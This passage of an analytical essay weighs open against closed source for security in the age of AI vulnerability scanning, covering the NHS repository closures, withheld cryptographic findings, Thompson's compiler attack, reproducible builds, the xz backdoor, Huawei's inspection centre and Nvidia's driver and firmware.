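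The later version adds several exceptions. One comes from Rescorla, who argued that publishing patches could do more harm than good. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so unpatched computers become easy to attack, and patched ones are barely safer than before if many other flaws remain. Anderson noted that most network attacks at the time used vulnerabilities that already had a patch. Publishing the source makes this problem somewhat worse, since attackers can read the changed lines directly instead of comparing two binaries, but how quickly users install patches probably matters more.

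Faults can also resemble one another, so finding one can quickly lead to others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had studied them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and many more soon followed. Anderson, who helped develop some of the attacks and so had an interest in their importance, judged that they had made the technology largely ineffective. Still, the case shows the danger of a closed design, which banks can depend on for decades before anyone hostile examines it.

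Attackers tend to search harder for flaws than defenders do. When the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany had no legal way to watch it and put considerable energy into breaking the system. In Anderson's experience, evaluators paid by the vendor are often much less effective.

Anderson's attempt to test the model on real products was less convincing. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, but Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. By the formula, it should have been that much more reliable. Anderson inferred that Linux had better initial code or more effective testing, but raw counts of reports can't settle such a comparison. He also suggested a better test, which was to follow a program that had split into open and closed versions.

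### What AI does to λ

AI has made source code much easier to search. But λ compares searching without the source to searching with it, so it stays the same if AI makes both a hundred times faster. It falls only if AI helps more with compiled programs than with source code. λ would not matter in Anderson's ideal case, but it matters a great deal when the owner has the source and attackers don't.

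Owners can now use that advantage on a much larger scale. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system code-named MDASH that uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to search Microsoft's private source code. Some agents look for possible faults, others argue for and against each one, and others try to trigger it to prove it is real. MDASH helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in the networking and authentication parts of Windows. Four were critical, and attackers could have reached most of the 16 over a network without a password.

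Microsoft also tested MDASH on faults the company already knew about. In StorageDrive, a sample driver with 21 planted vulnerabilities, the system found all 21 and raised no false alarms. Microsoft uses this driver in job interviews and has never published it, so the models can hardly have learned the answers in training. On older versions of two Windows components, MDASH found 96% of 28 past vulnerabilities in one and all seven in the other. Microsoft cautions that these results do not predict how many future faults the system will find, and the models may have seen public descriptions of the old vulnerabilities. The planted faults and the 16 new ones are therefore better evidence, although Microsoft was testing a system it was also offering to customers in a trial.

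These results weaken Anderson's reason for dismissing the staff's advantage. In the example above, 30 employees contributed 60,000 hours of testing with the source. If AI agents raised that to the equivalent of 6 million hours and λ stayed at 100, the staff's testing would be equivalent to 600 million hours without the source, compared with 60 million from outsiders. An attacker would then need about ten times as long as with a published program that had been tested for the same number of hours. If λ fell to 2, the attacker would need only about 9% longer. An open-source program could also make up the difference if outsiders ran enough scans of their own, as several companies did in 2026.

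The value of λ for current AI models therefore matters a great deal, but it can't be measured from MDASH's results, because MDASH works with the source. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems, made long before models could read code. The makers of the forum software Discourse say AI models can find vulnerabilities in binaries and in the interfaces of running services, but they give no figures. A good experiment would have the same model search the same programs with and without the source, and compare how many real faults it found for the same money.

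The answer probably depends on the kind of software. An attacker targeting Windows has the binary and can study it for as long as they like. When a company runs its program on its own servers, attackers see only the server's responses and the code sent to the user's browser. λ may be much higher for these hosted services, so they have the best case for keeping code private.

### Projects that closed their source

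Cal.com, a hosted online scheduling service, stopped publishing its main code in April 2026, after five years. Its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, compared open source to giving attackers the blueprints of a vault. He wrote that finding a vulnerability used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can point an AI model at public code. He also complained that each AI scanner found different faults, so the company could not tell what was secure. Cal.com still offers a separate open-source version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists, and hopes to reopen its main code.

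Discourse (2026) answered that it would stay open. It argued that much of a web application's code reaches the user's browser anyway, and that closing the rest mainly reduces the number of defenders who can inspect it. Its staff scan the whole program with AI in each release cycle. When a model flags a possible vulnerability, an agent has to demonstrate it on a working copy of Discourse before a person looks at it. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues that these scans had found. A full scan could cost about $2,000 at retail prices, or about $50 under a subscription.

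The 50 repairs show that Discourse can find its own faults, but they don't show that publishing the code helped. A company with closed source could run the same scans without giving attackers the code. Discourse's better argument is that developers look for faults earlier when they know strangers will read their code. This is plausible, and Anderson also thought that public code might encourage more careful work. But Discourse's main evidence is its own judgement that 13 years of openness have not made it less secure. It also suspects that Cal.com's real reasons were commercial, such as fear of competitors copying the product, but offers no direct evidence.

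Cal.com also can't withdraw the copies of its code that people already have, a problem that is even more serious for the published weights of AI models. Pumfleet says the company had already rewritten core parts such as authentication and data handling, and the Linux news site It's FOSS observes that the public code and the running service were fairly different by then. These differences make the old copies less useful to attackers. They also make Cal.com a poor version of the experiment Anderson wanted, since the open and closed programs no longer share the same core.

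England's National Health Service (NHS) closed far more code. On April 29, NHS England gave its teams until May 11 to make their public repositories (online stores of code) private by default. Researchers had told NHS England that Anthropic's Mythos model could find vulnerabilities in open-source software across the NHS, according to the patient-safety site pslhub. mHealthSpot's *NHS closes hundreds of open source repositories over AI security fears* reports that the internal guidance warned that public repositories could reveal code, design decisions and configuration details that attackers might use.

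One of the researchers who had found the vulnerabilities said that closing the code "will not improve security". If the faults were in common open-source components, private repositories might hide which components the NHS used, but attackers could still read their source code. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the NHS's digital unit, objected in a post quoted in LWN's *Eden: NHS goes to war against open source* that most of the repositories held material such as data sets, guidance and research tools, which could not realistically lead to a security incident. An open letter against the closures had 74 signatures when Digital Health published *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*.

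On May 14 the British government published contrary advice. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* states that the main danger comes from weaknesses in a system and the inability to fix them quickly. Publishing the code does not create these weaknesses, but it can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty", and AI may increase that effect. The guidance tells departments to "keep open by default" and to close code sparingly. Willison (2026) singled out this recommendation in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*. In *Open by Default After AI*, Kimmich and John (2026) criticised NHS England for publishing no threat analysis and no evidence that the closures had removed any meaningful advantage for attackers.

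In Anderson's terms, the government thinks λ is somewhat above 1 but slow repair matters more. Its guidance is based on user research, not a measurement of how much faster attackers work with the source. Its advice to decide case by case still seems better than closing all source code. Making a research tool's source private inconveniences its users and protects almost nobody, while doing the same for a hosted service that holds patients' records might gain some time for repairs.

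### Newly found weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 AI companies faced a different question about secrecy, how to handle an attack on cryptography that is already public and used almost everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods used to protect internet traffic. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a better-written program would not fix them. The companies had reported them to the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are not publishing their methods.

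Anthropic had published earlier results of this kind. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November the company showed outside cryptographers and the US government new results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newest encryption standards. It published the results on November 30, after concluding that they posed no practical threat. The companies withheld the December findings because they concerned cryptography in use.

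Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle whether they were right. It requires a cipher to stay secure when the enemy knows its design, but doesn't cover how soon someone who finds a way to break the cipher should publish it. The usual 90 days' notice may be enough for an ordinary vulnerability, but replacing a cryptographic method across the internet takes years. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish replacing it in their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Developers cannot fix these weaknesses as soon as someone finds them, so Anderson's equivalence does not apply, and publishing a working attack early would help attackers much more than defenders.

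Whether to continue the research is more controversial. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to suspend it, and the agency did not immediately respond to AFP, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open study and attack, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.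 Two rival companies found weaknesses separately within months, which makes it more likely that a third group will too. (The companies do not say whether they found the same ones.)

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the assurance that there is no immediate threat. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, the cryptographers who assessed the lattice papers, urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. Failed attacks are worth reporting because they are the reason people trust a cipher. Some critics blamed Anthropic's weeks of secrecy about the lattice papers for needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on people who speculated before the results were out.

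A warning can help attackers even if it doesn't reveal the method. On December 2 the NSA urged an immediate move to newer cryptography, and the next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used standard. Attackers can guess from this where to look, much as they can use a published fix to find where a flaw was. The companies have given no date for publishing their methods. If Anderson was right that vendors do little without a threat of eventual publication, setting a date would give slower organisations a reason to hurry.

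## Can outsiders check what is really running?

Reading source code tells people what a program does only if the running copy comes from that code. Users often can't tell whether it does, and in Cal.com's case it no longer did. An overseer therefore needs evidence linking the running program to the source, as well as permission to read the source.

### Thompson's compiler

A running program can differ from its source code even when every source file is public and clean. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie, explained how tampering with the compiler could cause this. The Unix C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler binary to build each new version.

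Thompson first changed the compiler to add a hidden function to only one program, the Unix login program, which checks passwords. Whenever the compiler compiled it, the resulting binary accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. The login program's source was still clean, but the trick was obvious in the compiler's own source, and Thompson thought even a casual reader would become suspicious.

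Thompson therefore added a second hidden function. When the compiler compiled its own source, this function inserted both hidden functions into the new binary. He compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both functions from the source. Anyone who later built a compiler from the clean source had to use the corrupted binary, and so got another corrupted compiler. No source file contained anything wrong, but Thompson could still log in as any user.

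He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had taken the idea for the trick from an Air Force review of an earlier operating system. He added that it would also work in other tools that process programs, and even in the low-level code inside hardware, where it would be harder still to find.

The security researcher David A. Wheeler recounts on his *Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson really installed such a compiler, though he never released it to outsiders. A mistake made the binary one byte longer every time somebody recompiled it. Its users noticed the growth and tinkered until the self-copying broke, but Thompson was never sure they had understood what was happening.

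Attackers have since used simpler versions of this attack. In 2015 somebody persuaded app developers to use a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which added malicious code to the apps they built. One security company estimated that more than 4,000 iPhone apps, including WeChat, carried the code. The developers had full access to their own source code, but reading it would not have revealed the malicious code, because Xcode added it when building the apps.

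### Reproducible builds

An attacker can also break into the computer that builds the binary, without changing the compiler. Attackers did this to SolarWinds, a company that sells network-management software, in an attack that became public in December 2020. They inserted their code during the build, which led to a serious data breach across several branches of the US government.

Reproducible builds are the main defence against this kind of attack. A build is reproducible if everyone who starts from the same source code and the same tools gets exactly the same binary, down to the last bit. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, describe a check that works roughly like this:

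1. The developers publish the source code, along with the exact versions of the tools and components they used to build it.
2. Several people who don't depend on one another build the program on their own computers.
3. Each of them publishes a checksum of the result, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes.
4. A user computes the checksum of the downloaded copy and refuses to run it if the number differs from theirs.

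An attacker who breaks into the vendor's build computer now produces a binary that nobody else can reproduce. To go unnoticed, the attacker would have to corrupt the other builders too, or at least half of them if users follow the majority.

Ordinary builds of the same source code differ for harmless reasons. Many tools write the current date or the build folder's name into the binary. Others process files in whatever order the computer lists them. Developers have to remove these differences before a mismatch can suggest tampering. Debian, a large Linux distribution, tests for them by building every package twice under conditions as different as possible, with the second computer's clock set 18 months ahead. By 2021 more than 95% of its roughly 30,000 packages passed, which left up to about 1,500 that did not.

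Debian's figure shows that people could check most packages, but gives little indication of how many anyone had checked. The Open Source Security Foundation makes this distinction in its glossary entry *Reproducible Build*, which counts a build as verified only after someone independent has reproduced it. Lamb and Zacchiroli also noted that nobody yet had a practical way to gather results from many builders without a central server, which would itself be an obvious target. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *Lila* (2026) presents a tool for decentralised monitoring.

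The makers of Tor Browser, which people use to hide their identity online, adopted reproducible builds to protect their users from targeted attacks, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025). But reproducible builds don't defeat Thompson's attack. If all the builders use the same corrupted compiler, they get the same corrupted binary, and their checksums agree.

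### Compiling with a second compiler

Wheeler's answer to Thompson is a test called diverse double-compiling, which he developed from an idea by the programmer Henry Spencer. Suppose people suspect a compiler, A, that its developers built with an earlier copy of itself. The testers have A's published source code and an unrelated compiler, T.

1. They compile A's source with T. The result is a new compiler. Its binary looks quite different from A, because T translates code in its own way, but it should do the same job, since it comes from the same source.
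2. They use this new compiler to compile A's source again.
3. They compare the second result with A, bit by bit.

If A is honest, then A and the compiler from the first step are two translations of one text. They should therefore turn the same input into the same output, and the second result will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's hidden functions, the second result will lack them and the comparison will fail. Writing c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from source s, the test is whether

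c(s, c(s, T)) = A

The test depends on reproducible builds, because the compiler must give the same output every time. T can be a poor compiler, and can even contain hidden functions, as long as none of them affects this test. The defender can choose or write T after the attack, so an attacker can hardly prepare for it.

Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and tried it on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate Trojan horse. The method has rarely been used in practice. He knows of one public case besides his own, in which developers checked the compiler GNU Mes on three Linux distributions and got identical binaries each time. He considers this helpful but limited, because all three distributions used versions of GCC and shared many other components.

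A match shows only that people can judge the compiler by its source code. They still have to read that code, which may contain something unwelcome. The method is also limited when applied to hardware, because nobody has an equally simple way to compare two chips, and chip designers are often legally barred from seeing what is inside the components they buy. Outsiders also can't fully check graphics chips that run closed firmware.

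### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attacker got a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, past these defences by becoming one of the people who published the source. The attacker worked for more than two years on xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, won its maintainer's trust and gained the right to publish new versions. Two of those versions, from late February and March 9, contained the backdoor. Part of it was only in the released packages, and Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) warned that anyone looking at the public repository would find nothing wrong.

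Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that remote logins on Debian's development version were using a lot of processor time. He first thought somebody had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, then found that the problem came from the xz project itself. He reported this on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). Freund wrote that the contributor involved might have been the victim of a break-in, but he thought this less likely because the same person had discussed supposed fixes for the resulting problems on several mailing lists (quoted in Delalande, 2024).

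Reproducible builds alone would not have caught the backdoor, because everyone who built xz from the released package would have got the same backdoored binary. Digital signatures, which show who approved a file, didn't help either. Liguori (2024) pointed out on the same list that the attacker clearly had the project's signing key, and advised against trusting even the project's older packages. Comparing the package with the repository would have shown a difference, but released packages often include generated files that the repository lacks, so the difference might not have alarmed anyone.

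Advocates of openness can fairly claim the investigation as a success. Freund didn't need the project's permission to trace a slow login to its cause, compare the package with the repository and publish what he found. Others joined within hours. A user of a proprietary program who noticed the same delay could only have studied the binary or reported the problem to the vendor and waited.

The case also counts against openness, because the attacker got in by contributing, and no one found the backdoor through ordinary code review. Freund found it because it slowed something down, much as the extra bytes in Thompson's compiler attracted attention. A more careful attacker might have avoided the slowdown.

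The weakness comes more from open development than from published source. SQLite's source is public, but its restrictions on outside contributions would have largely blocked this kind of attack. However, a maintainer who accepts no help has to do all the work alone, and the maintainer of xz was already overworked. Proprietary companies can also hire a dishonest programmer, and the SolarWinds attackers got their code into a product without contributing openly. One case on each side is too few to tell which kind of project attackers enter more often.

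### Huawei's inspectors

The owner of proprietary software can also show the source code to chosen outsiders. Britain tried this on a large scale with Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for telephone and broadband networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government.

Huawei owned the centre, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed it. The centre's staff, fewer than 40 people, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined source code and tested equipment that British operators used or planned to use. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the work and published annual reports. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year that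 the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

In 2018 the inspectors evaluated 39 products and told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, according to the board's *Annual Report 2019*. Many were basic mistakes with serious consequences. The NCSC attributed them to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

Matching the source code to the equipment was much harder. The board's *Annual Report 2020* describes a first attempt in 2011, which failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. The company promised in December 2016 to provide all of the code, and seems to have done so from 2017.

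In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" because it could not trace the products back to the code the centre had examined. Its three previous reports had all concluded that any risks to national security "had been mitigated", according to The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn*. The board gave those earlier assurances before anyone had shown that the products in use ran the code the centre had inspected.

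By the next report, the centre had managed a repeatable build of one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks. Mundane problems made builds hard to repeat. Huawei's build computers contained leftover code from earlier builds, and some of its tools were long out of support or gave different results from run to run. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The inspectors were asking only for a binary equivalent to Huawei's, not for identical files.

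They succeeded with eight builds in 2019. This gave the board confidence that the inspectors had examined the specific products in use, but Huawei was still doing the matching as a special project for Britain rather than as part of its normal work, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. The board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded progress in line with expectations on another eight builds, and a promise from Huawei to cover every product it officially released for British networks from December 2020. It also found no overall improvement in software quality. As the board had noted earlier, showing that a binary comes from certain source code does not make either secure.

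The arrangement also gave the overseers some power to require changes. After the centre found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment in 2019, the NCSC required Huawei to repair them and rewrite the code that caused them. Huawei fixed the faults on time, but in doing so added a command that switched off other protections. By the end of 2020 it had rewritten some of the code.

Yet the inspectors depended on Huawei for code, equipment and money. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the inspectors examined, and the board objected. American sanctions did more damage. After the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei's supply of components in May 2020, the NCSC feared that it could no longer give sufficient assurance about some products. That July, the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks. Its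 *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced binding orders to 35 operators to complete the removal by the end of 2027.

### Public source, chosen inspectors or neither

| What an overseer wants to establish | Public source | Private source shown to inspectors | No inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the source code tells the program to do | Anyone competent can read it | The inspectors can read what the owner supplies | Outsiders have to infer it from the binary or from tests |
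| Whether the running program comes from that source | Anyone can check, given the binary and a reproducible build | The inspectors can check, given all the code and the build tools | Outsiders cannot check |
| Whether others can check the overseer | Yes, by repeating the work | Only if they get access too | Only by repeating the tests |

Public source is best where users have the binary. Different people can read the code and repeat each other's builds, so nobody has to trust a single inspector. Huawei supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, and the centre had to analyse each version separately. The centre had no evidence that foreign customers used the same versions, so it couldn't benefit from inspections abroad. With public code and reproducible builds, people in different countries can confirm that they are examining the same software.

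This advantage is much smaller for a program that runs on its owner's servers. The owner can publish clean source code and run something else, and users have no binary to compare with the published code. An inspector with access to the servers could learn more about a closed service than the public can about an open one. Phone apps can have a milder form of this problem. The messaging company Telegram supports reproducible builds so that people can check its apps, but it says that Apple encrypts the apps it distributes, which makes it hard for users to extract the binary.

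Even without inspecting a program, an overseer can test how it behaves, as outside testers do with closed AI models. Tests can reveal faults that nobody would notice in the source code, but they are weak against a deliberately hidden function. Thompson's login program, for example, would have behaved normally for every password except his.

Inspection by a chosen few also requires the public to trust the inspectors. Huawei's Oversight Board reduced this problem by publishing its reports without a secret annex, so outsiders could see how limited its assurance was. British ministers have since proposed a less open way to exclude suppliers from critical industries. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments that would let ministers ban a supplier's products without publicly naming the supplier. Outsiders would then have little chance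 of judging whether the ban was justified.

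## Graphics drivers and firmware

Drivers and firmware are harder for outsiders to inspect than most software. A driver runs inside the kernel, so a mistake in it can crash the whole machine, and a vulnerability can give an attacker full control. Writing a driver also requires knowing how the device works, and often only the manufacturer does. Stallman ran into this problem with a printer. It now affects the graphics chips used to train most large AI models, and Nvidia is the leading maker of those chips.

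A program that trains a model reaches an Nvidia chip through several layers:

1. The application is the training program itself. It describes the calculations in general terms.
2. The user-side driver translates them into instructions for a particular chip. It runs with the same limited privileges as an ordinary program. Nvidia's includes CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run calculations on its chips.
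3. The kernel driver gives programs access to the chip and its memory. It consists of modules, pieces of code that Linux loads into the kernel.
4. Firmware runs on small processors inside the graphics chip. It starts the chip and manages things like its speed and power.
5. The chip does the calculations.

People who call a graphics driver "open source" may mean only the kernel driver. An owner can then read the code for that layer and still know little about the layers above and below it.

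### Faults in Linux drivers

Drivers have had a bad reputation since 2001, when *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors*, by Chou, Yang and colleagues, compared them with the rest of Linux. The team wrote twelve automatic checkers, each looking for violations of one rule. One rule was that kernel code must release any lock it takes to stop other parts of the kernel from changing the same data at the same time. The checkers found 1,025 faults in 21 versions of Linux spanning seven years.

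Drivers made up about 70% of the code, so they would have had the most faults even if their authors were no more careless than anyone else. To correct for this, the team divided the faults of each kind by the number of places where a programmer could have made that mistake:

error rate = faults / opportunities

For four kinds of mistake, the error rate in drivers was at least about three times the rate elsewhere. For mistakes involving locks, it was almost seven times as high.

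Chou and colleagues suggested two reasons. People who write drivers tend to know the device better than the operating system, so they misuse parts of the kernel they don't fully understand. Drivers also get less testing, because every Linux user runs the core kernel, but only a few sites may own a given device. The second reason fits Raymond's claim about many eyeballs well. Driver code was as public as the core kernel's, but it had fewer users to run into its faults.

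The sevenfold figure became famous, although it came from only 26 locking faults. The checkers found mostly simple mistakes, and the team counted trivial and serious ones equally.

Palix, Thomas and colleagues returned to the question ten years later in *Faults in Linux* (2011), and their longer paper, *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014), extended the results to Linux 3.0. Chou's team had never released its checkers, so Palix and colleagues had to write new ones from the published descriptions. They first tried these on the last version that Chou's team had examined, where they found 569 faults and an error rate for locks in drivers more than eight times the rate elsewhere. The lock result depends on only five faults, so it is weak confirmation of the earlier finding.

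Palix and colleagues found that between the end of 2003 and July 2011 the kernel more than doubled in size, yet the number of faults per line fell. Drivers still had the most faults in total, but their fault rate was now lower than that of file systems or processor-specific code. Palix and colleagues think the 2001 study helped by drawing attention to drivers. This is plausible, though Linux developers had also changed how they worked and replaced most of the code in the meantime.

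Faults still lasted two and a half to three years on average, though those likely to cause visible trouble lasted as little as one year. Less visible faults can also be dangerous. At least one fault of a kind that Palix and colleagues rated as unlikely to cause crashes had allowed an attacker to gain full control of a machine.

Both teams could do this work because the source code for the Linux kernel's drivers is public. Neither study covered Nvidia's closed driver, which was not part of that code. The studies show that open drivers can improve a great deal, but not whether closed drivers were better or worse.

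### How Nvidia opened its kernel driver

In June 2008 a group of Linux kernel developers publicly objected to closed drivers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer, announced their statement on the kernel mailing list (greg k-h (2008), in *Position Statement on Linux Kernel Modules*). Jackson (2008), in *Linux Developers Condemn Binary Drivers*, counted 141 signatures by June 23. The statement, which is still in the Linux kernel documentation as *Kernel Driver Statement*, describes any closed module as "harmful and undesirable". The signatories complained that such modules made Linux less stable and harder to maintain, and cut users off from the help of other Linux developers, but they did not mention attackers.

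Nvidia refused to open its driver, saying it wanted to protect the intellectual property the driver contained, "both in hardware and in software", according to Linux Magazine's *Nvidia Says No to Open Source Driver*. It also said that it had its own kernel engineers and did not expect anyone else to debug its modules. That was a reasonable answer to kernel developers who did not want extra work, but less help to customers whose cards Nvidia no longer cared about. Hackaday later accused the company of neglecting its driver for older but usable cards.

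Volunteers had meanwhile written their own driver, called Nouveau. Nvidia made this harder by moving functions such as control of the chip's clock speed into signed firmware, which the chip accepts only if it carries Nvidia's digital signature. Nouveau's developers were free to write the driver as they liked, but without usable firmware they could not run newer cards at full speed.

In May 2022 Nvidia changed course and released its kernel modules as open source, starting with its 515 driver series. The code was ready for use on data-centre chips from the recent Turing and Ampere generations, but support for desktop cards was still at an early stage. Nvidia expected outsiders' reviews to improve quality and security. It also wanted customers to be able to trace problems through the driver, which the developers had asked for in 2008. Open modules can also use more of the kernel's functions,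 because Linux checks each module's licence and restricts closed ones.

Development stayed partly closed. Nvidia works on a shared internal version of the code and publishes a snapshot with each release. Outsiders can propose changes under a contributor agreement, but an accepted change appears only in a later snapshot and may not have a separate record of who made it.

*NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) reports that by July 2024 the open modules performed as well as the closed ones or better. Nvidia therefore made them the default from the 560 series onwards. Sixteen years earlier it had refused to publish its kernel driver, but now its most advanced AI hardware, the Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms, worked only with the open modules. Armstrong points out that the same driver serves a laptop and the largest AI workloads in the cloud.

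### What moved into firmware

Nvidia could open the kernel driver partly because that driver now did less. Since the Turing generation, Nvidia's chips have contained a management processor called the GPU System Processor (GSP). Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that the GSP can start and manage the chip, which the driver traditionally did from the computer's main processor. Nvidia says this can improve performance because the GSP has quicker access to the chip's internals. The open modules depend on the GSP, so Nvidia can't offer them for older chips.

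The clearest evidence that part of the old driver moved is a note Nvidia attached when it gave Linux the firmware files for Nouveau. In the note, quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, Nvidia explains that its proprietary driver has one portion on the main processor and another on the GSP, and that the firmware files contain the GSP portion. Nvidia supplies these files only as binaries. They took up 62 megabytes for three generations of chips, compared with 80 megabytes for all the graphics firmware of its rival AMD going back more than a decade. File size is a poor measure of what code controls, though, and AMD's chips need binary firmware too.

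Hackaday wrote in 2022 that much of the code from Nvidia's closed driver now ran on a different processor and was just as hard to inspect as before. In *Open Source?*, cypherpunks2 (2025), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, argued that moving the code let Nvidia open its driver without revealing anything new about how its chips work, and noted that the open driver can't switch the GSP off.

The technical part of this criticism is mostly right, and Nvidia's own documents support it. Hackaday was apparently wrong to describe the open modules as new code unrelated to the closed driver, since Nvidia says both come from the same source. The motive is harder to establish. Nvidia may have built the GSP for performance and found only later that it made opening the driver easier. Either way, the intellectual property that Nvidia wanted to protect in 2008 no longer has to be in the kernel driver.

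The kernel driver has full control of the computer, so publishing it lets people read the code that could do the most damage to the rest of the machine. This is very useful to an administrator worried about a break-in. It helps an inspector much less if they want to know whether the chip can limit its own speed or refuse certain work, because the answer may be in the firmware. The open driver shows which requests it sends to the GSP, but the inspector still can't read the code that carries them out.

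CUDA and the rest of the user-space driver are also closed. Nvidia said in 2022 that its release of open kernel modules did not change them, and they were still proprietary in 2026, when the Linux distribution Void adopted those modules (Linuxiac's *Void Linux Switches Main NVIDIA Package to Open Kernel Modules*).

### Drivers from outside Nvidia

In 2026 the open modules became harder to avoid. In the 595 series, Nvidia's closed modules support only the generations from Turing to Hopper, while Blackwell and later generations need the open ones. Confidential computing, a set of features that protect a customer's data from the machine's operator, also requires the open modules.

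Nvidia and the Linux company Red Hat are also working on Nova, a driver meant to replace Nvidia's separate modules with code inside Linux. IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux* reported in October that John Hubbard of Nvidia and Danilo Krummrich of Red Hat had presented its progress at a conference in Prague. Nova can start the GSP's firmware on chips from Turing to Blackwell and perform some basic functions, but it can't yet replace the existing modules for everyday use. If it succeeds, outsiders will be able to follow the driver's development as well as read the finished code, though the firmware will still come from Nvidia.

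Outside developers have written nvdriver, a replacement for Nvidia's main kernel module, without Nvidia's help. They released version 0.2 on December 1, 2026. They used AI-assisted reverse engineering, according to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support*. The driver works with existing CUDA software but removes several of Nvidia's software restrictions. For example, consumer cards can exchange data directly, and one card can serve several virtual machines. On the Tesla V100, an older data-centre chip, nvdriver also raises the memory speed to 26% above Nvidia's standard setting, according to Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*.

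This is useful evidence about where a manufacturer can put a restriction that owners cannot remove. If only the kernel driver enforces a limit, an owner can replace the driver, and keeping the source closed delays this less now that AI can help with reverse engineering. But nvdriver still needs Nvidia's firmware, and its developers have tested it most thoroughly on the V100, which predates the Turing generation and so has no GSP. They have not yet shown that they can override a limit that signed firmware enforces on a current chip.

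### The H20 and chips that report their location

Who controls a chip became a diplomatic question in 2025. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to sell there within the rules. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for chips that report their location, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

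Nvidia denied the allegation. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, published on August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a secret way to disable a chip would be a vulnerability that hackers and hostile governments could find and use. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. He accepted features such as remotely locking a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

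Reber's argument is a good reason for a company not to build a backdoor, but it can't prove that Nvidia didn't build one. The H20 belongs to the Hopper generation, so a Chinese inspector could read the open kernel modules that run it, but could not read the source code of its firmware or see inside the chip. Monitoring the computer's network traffic could help detect a remote command, and an owner could block such commands by keeping the machine off the internet. But a hidden function could also be triggered by a certain date or an unusual piece of data, much as Thompson's was triggered by his password. Even if Nvidia's denial is true, closed firmware leaves the company with no convincing way to show this to a customer who distrusts it.

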